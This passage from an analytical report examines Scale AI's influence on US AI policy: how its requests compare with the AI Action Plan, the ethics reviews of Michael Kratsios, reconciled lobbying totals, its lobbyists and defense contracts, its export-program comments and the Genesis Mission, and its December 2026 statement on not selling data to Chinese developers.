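| Protect: review existing export controls before adding new ones | Proposed new controls on components of chipmaking equipment, without a general review first |
| Protect: enforce existing controls better | Proposed location checks on advanced chips and more monitoring abroad |
| Promote: give allies full access to US AI technology | Called for a program to export complete packages of American chips, models and software |
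| Unleash: use more AI in government | Called for giving language models to federal employees whose work would benefit, and for faster military adoption |
| Innovate: favor innovation in regulation but keep guardrails | Called for removing burdensome rules and steering federal AI money away from states with restrictive laws |
| Innovate: train people to build, adjust and evaluate AI | Called for AI training and retraining across many occupations |

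The match between Scale's comments and the plan is weak evidence of influence, because other companies wanted much the same things. The White House received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws, help in exporting American AI, more infrastructure and faster adoption by government. Google wanted a federal law to override state rules and more government use of AI. Anthropic also supported government adoption and asked for national security testing and tighter chip controls.

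Scale did less well on its more distinctive requests, which are a better test. In his January letter to Trump, Wang had asked for a larger share of federal AI spending to go to data and for every agency's data to be ready for AI by 2027. The plan called for better scientific datasets, which could bring Scale some work, but set no spending share or government-wide deadline. In April, Wang had also asked Congress for a single federal standard for AI. The plan put financial pressure on states but could not override their laws, which would take an act of Congress.

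The plan gave CAISI a central role in evaluating advanced models for national security risks and encouraged agencies to test AI systems for their own uses. Scale had long argued for more testing, and in its July post it mentioned developing evaluation criteria with CAISI. But the plan did not reserve a role for outside testing companies, so more government testing could bring Scale more business, or agencies could do the work themselves.

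In the July post, Scale listed three "essential priorities" from its submission and left out Protect, the heading that covered export controls, without giving a reason. The plan had adopted the stronger enforcement Scale asked for under that heading, but not the review. Leaving the heading out made it easier for Scale to claim close agreement with the plan.

Kratsios publicly promoted one of the shared ideas. He said that exporting American AI as a package would make it easier for foreign governments to adopt (Collins, 2025, *OSTP Director Discusses American AI Export Stack, Safety Institute Rebranding*). This was good for Scale, but also for American chipmakers and model developers.

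Kratsios also held some of his views before he joined Scale, having promoted AI in government and a "light-touch" approach to regulation in the first Trump administration. Scale may have hired him partly because his views already suited it. He could still have picked up ideas there, or given its proposals more attention than those of a company he didn't know. The conflict rules allowed him to consider Scale's proposals.

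The Revolving Door Project's criticism of Kratsios extends beyond Scale. The group objects to an official moving between the AI industry and government while writing policies the industry wants, and it says the advisory council he co-chairs consists almost entirely of industry executives and AI investors. It also notes that Scale received seven Defense Department contracts totaling $12.3 million during Trump's second term, but it gives no evidence that Kratsios was involved in them.

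On June 11, the day after Kratsios signed his 2026 financial disclosure report, an OSTP official certified that, based on the information in it, he had complied with the applicable laws and regulations. OGE certified the report on July 10. Neither review corrected the impossible 2021 departure date. The OSTP official works in the office Kratsios runs, which is normal in federal agencies and makes OGE's second review more valuable. The reviews did not examine whom he met or whose advice he took on AI policy.

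## Lobbying, defense contracts and China policy after Meta's investment, June 2025 to December 2026

Meta, a competitor of several of Scale's customers, took a 49 percent stake in the company in June 2025. Raising.fi's funding database entry *Scale AI* dates the $14.3 billion investment to June 13. Wang, Scale's best-known advocate in Washington, left to lead AI work at Meta, and Jason Droege ran Scale until deSouza took over in July 2026. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy and government relations, signed its later requests to the government.

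### How much Scale spends on lobbying

Scale's lobbying spending has probably about doubled since 2024, although one published figure suggests it nearly quadrupled. The table combines yearly totals from the Revolving Door Project with later figures from Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying and legislation.

| Period | Published total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, from April | $340,000 | Revolving Door Project |
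| 2022 | $1,170,000 | Revolving Door Project |
| 2023 | $860,000 | Revolving Door Project |
| 2024 | $860,000 | Revolving Door Project |
| April to June 2025 | $230,000 | Legis1, from Scale's own report |
| Four quarters, probably July 2025 to June 2026 | $3,150,000 | Legis1, probably counting some fees twice |

Scale's own lobbying reports include the fees it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports to Scale's counts those fees twice. Scale reported $230,000 for April to June 2025. Cornerstone Government Affairs (2025), an outside firm, reported $60,000 from Scale for January to March 2025. S-3 Group (2025), another outside firm, reported $60,000 for October to December 2024, and it reported the same amount for July to September 2025. If each firm also received $60,000 for April to June 2025, adding all three reports would give $350,000, but Scale would have spent only $230,000,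 of which $120,000 went to the firms and $110,000 to its own staff and other costs.

Legis1 read the $230,000 as a sign that Scale was using its own lobbyists instead of outside firms, but S-3 Group's reports from before and after that quarter make this unlikely. Legis1 also put Scale's total lobbying through June 2025 at $5.2 million, including $3.03 million from in-house reports. If Scale followed the filing rules, the $3.03 million already included the other $2.17 million.

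The $3.15 million figure probably has the same flaw, though Legis1 did not explain its method. Even if it does, Scale spent at least half that amount, about $1.58 million, because the total in its in-house reports includes its fees to outside firms and so cannot be smaller than those fees. If in-house reports made up the same share of this figure as of the earlier $5.2 million, Scale spent about $1.8 million.

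The older totals are mostly consistent with other figures. Scale AI reported $120,000 for one of its three quarters as a registered lobbying client in 2021, which is in line with the $340,000 total for that year. Legis1's average of $213,333 per report is about $853,000 a year, close to the totals for 2023 and 2024. But the Revolving Door Project's four yearly figures add up to $3.23 million, while Legis1's in-house total leaves at most $2.8 million for those years. Either the project counted some outside fees twice or Legis1 missed some reports. The jump in 2022 may therefore have been smaller than it looks.

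Scale still spends much less on lobbying than the leading AI developers. Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year. That is more than the highest estimate of what Scale spent in a full year. Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, spent $5.99 million in the second quarter.

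Scale's increase was also part of a wider rise in lobbying by AI companies. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose by nearly 70 percent in 2025 and Anthropic's more than quadrupled, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) put the combined lobbying spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier.

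### Who lobbies for Scale

Scale AI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March lists three in-house lobbyists. Fenkell was once legislative director for Mark Sanford, a Republican congressman from South Carolina. Ariel Marshall, who leads Scale's work with Congress, worked for Senator Jeanne Shaheen, a Democrat, for eight years and was then chief of staff in the office of the Energy Department's under secretary for science and innovation from 2023 to 2025. Jonathan Van Buren worked for four Indiana Republicans, most recently Representative Erin Houchin. In mid-2025 the team also included Alexander Hunt Davis, a former parliamentarian of the House Appropriations Committee.

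Scale's outside lobbying firms also had people with experience in congressional spending. S-3 Group assigned four lobbyists to defense appropriations. Three had worked for the appropriations committees, and the fourth had been chief of staff to Susan Collins, who now chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee. Cornerstone's team included a former staff director of the House Appropriations Committee and former aides to both parties.

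Legis1 counted 38 active lobbyists for Scale, but such counts are a poor measure of effort. Cornerstone Government Affairs listed 15 people on its report for early 2025, when Scale paid it $60,000, an average of $4,000 a person for the quarter. Some may have done little more than make a few calls. Scale also employed Mehlman Consulting.

In July 2025 Scale hired SHW Partners, a firm with a closer connection to the president. SHW's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists one lobbyist, Jason Miller, and gives no covered position for him. Press coverage of SHW's contract with the Indian embassy that year identified the firm's head as Miller, the longtime adviser to Trump's campaigns. According to Legis1, Miller was an aide to Representative Ric Keller, a Florida Republican, from 2001 to 2005, just outside the 20-year disclosure period. Campaign work is not a covered position, so the form did not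 require him to disclose his work for Trump, the tie most likely to interest a client.

SHW registered to work on budget, defense, labor and science issues. It said the goal was to "maintain top-rated positioning as entrepreneurs and enterprise solution-oriented problem solvers" in AI, without naming a bill, program or agency. SHW registered after Meta's investment but listed no other organization as helping to fund and supervise the work, so the form gives no sign of Meta's involvement.

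SHW filed to end the arrangement on July 27, 2026, and Legis1 found no disclosure of how much Scale had paid. A month later, VM Group registered to lobby for Scale on defense, with Phil MacNaughton Jr. and Chris Vieson as its lobbyists. Legis1 also dates MacNaughton's registration to August 2025, but this appears to be an error because Legis1 places VM Group's registration after SHW's departure.

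### Defense bills and contracts

Scale still lobbies more on defense than on any other subject. Legis1 counted 60 instances of lobbying on defense over five years, compared with 28 on science and technology, 25 on intelligence and nine on budgets. In early 2026 Scale lobbied Congress on AI policy for the intelligence agencies and on AI provisions in the NDAA and the defense appropriations bills. A contractor has reason to lobby on both kinds of bill, because the NDAA can create a program or set its rules, but the Pentagon usually cannot pay for it until Congress provides the money in an appropriations act.

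Congress has done at least one thing Scale wanted. In 2023, Wang asked for mandatory military testing of AI, and the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 established a Defense Department program for testing AI, according to Legis1. Scale's lobbying descriptions are too general to show whether it lobbied on that provision.

The value of Scale's Pentagon contracts depends heavily on whether one counts ceilings, the most an agency may spend under an agreement, or obligations, the money it has legally committed. Legis1 credited Scale with more than $350 million in federal contracts by adding a $250 million Defense Department purchasing agreement to a $99 million Army research contract. The purchasing agreement appears to be the 2022 testing agreement, which had a shared ceiling of $249 million and had brought Scale no committed money by April 2025. Legis1 elsewhere dates the $250 million contract to 2025,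 so it could be a separate award, but the nearly identical amounts make that less likely.

In July 2026, the Revolving Door Project published a total of $12.3 million for Trump's second term, which cannot include the full value of the Army contract or of the $500 million deal reported that May. The project may have counted only committed money or left out some agreements. For comparison, the encyclopedia entry *Scale AI* puts the company's 2024 revenue at $870 million. The large agreements could still bring in far more than $12.3 million, but their headline values are a poor measure of what the Pentagon has bought.

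### AI exports and the Genesis Mission

In late 2025 the Commerce Department asked for comments on the American AI Exports Program, through which the government would help groups of companies sell packages of American AI abroad. In its response, Scale AI divided AI into computing power, data, models and applications, and asked the department to treat applications separately from models. A government could then choose the best model for each task and replace it later without replacing everything built on it.

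Scale had a commercial reason to want this division. It prepares governments' data and builds applications for them, but does not make chips or leading general-purpose models. It was already working with Qatar on public services and with Oman on a national language model. Recognizing applications as a separate part of the package would help Scale join a consortium without competing with the model developers it depends on.

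Scale also opposed rigid eligibility rules. It wanted companies to form a new consortium for each project, change members as the technology changed, and bid against other American consortia for the same work. Chips would probably need to be American, it wrote, but data and some other parts could come from local partners. Flexible rules would suit a small supplier that cannot offer a complete package. But they would also leave the Commerce Department less sure who ends up handling the technology, which Scale did not address.

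Scale asked for diplomatic help more than money. It said companies often paid for early projects themselves, and that support from the State and Commerce departments could matter more in winning foreign customers. It also wanted the US government to promote American technical standards abroad, arguing that China's work in standards bodies had helped it sell 5G mobile equipment. Scale had earlier argued for spreading American testing standards, but it now put more emphasis on sales.

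The Genesis Mission, which Kratsios helped introduce in November 2025, directs the Energy Department and its national laboratories to use their scientific data in AI models. By the next quarter, Scale was lobbying both chambers of Congress and the department on it. Scale described the issue only as "Genesis Mission" in its lobbying report, so it is unclear whether the company wanted funding, a contract or a change in the program's terms. The mission fits Scale's business of preparing data for AI and Wang's earlier requests about government data. Axios reported that Anthropic lobbied on funding for the mission.

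The office where Marshall had worked until 2025 dealt with the department's science programs. Scale listed all three of its in-house lobbyists for the Genesis Mission but, as the rules allow, did not say which of them contacted the department. It listed no lobbying contact with the White House that quarter, the first in which Kratsios's recusal from Scale's affairs could have ended.

### Data sales to China

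On December 5, 2026, Scale published a statement that it does not train models for Chinese AI developers or sell them data. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) wrote that the policy was long-standing and had cost the company revenue, and called it "a bar others must meet too". He argued that training data contains the knowledge of the experts who made it and reveals what American developers are working on.

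Fenkell writes "SI" throughout the statement where Scale used to write "AI". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people, but he applies it to the whole field, including ordinary data suppliers. The change was recent. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, Mohamed's Scale post of November 4, still used "AI". People in Trump's circle were already using the new term, and the Project On Government Oversight captioned a picture of the president at a "Super Intelligence (AI) luncheon". Scale gave no reason for the switch, though it would make sense for a company that sells to the administration to adopt its vocabulary.

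The statement followed months of reports about Scale's rivals. In August Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, said that data companies should stop working for China if they wanted US government contracts. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) named four companies that had reportedly done business with Chinese developers: Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing. In November the news site ChinaTalk named nine, including those four but not Scale, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

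Its absence from both lists supports Scale's claim but does not prove it. The policy may also be newer than Fenkell suggests. He wrote that Scale had taken this position from its "earliest days", but *Forbes* reported in February 2024 that Scale had scrapped a deal with TikTok, then Chinese-owned, over security concerns. That supports his point about lost revenue, but it also means Scale was at first willing to deal with a Chinese-owned company.

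ChinaTalk said that data it reviewed indicated Mercor had sold the Chinese company Alibaba reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces that give a model tasks and feedback on its performance. Mercor also published a guide in which training on 1,928 expert-prepared tasks raised the success rate of Alibaba's model Qwen from 16 to 27 percent on a separate test. The guide shows how much such data can help a model, but it isn't evidence of a sale to Alibaba, because anyone can download Qwen and train it further.

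On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees addressed the issue in a joint report. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee found that American companies were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. The investigation was mainly about American businesses' use of Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Fenkell said the committees recommended that Congress examine the data sales. He welcomed the scrutiny and offered to share what Scale knew, but did not endorse a particular law.

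McCaul's demand would bar federal contractors from working for companies that the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies. A data firm could still sell to other Chinese developers, or give up government work and sell to anyone. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that officials could use existing law to stop the sales directly. That would also cover firms with no government contracts.

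Either approach would have to define what counts as a sale. Data companies sell finished datasets, training environments and the labor of experts who write or grade answers for one customer. They can sell a finished dataset to many buyers, so a rule that covered only direct sales might let a Chinese developer buy through a middleman. A very broad rule could restrict datasets that researchers publish openly. Fenkell's statement does not address these cases. His proposed standard of serving the United States and its "allies and partners" could include Scale's work in Qatar and Oman.

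New limits on data sales to Chinese AI developers would hurt Scale's rivals more than Scale. *Forbes* estimated, according to EconoTimes, that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. The estimate is shaky because it came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it is roughly right, a contract condition would force some of Scale's competitors to choose between Chinese customers and the Pentagon. Scale says it has no Chinese customers. A full ban on data sales could still hurt Scale indirectly, since rivals that lost their Chinese business would have more reason to compete for its American customers. Scale was more cautious about new chip controls.
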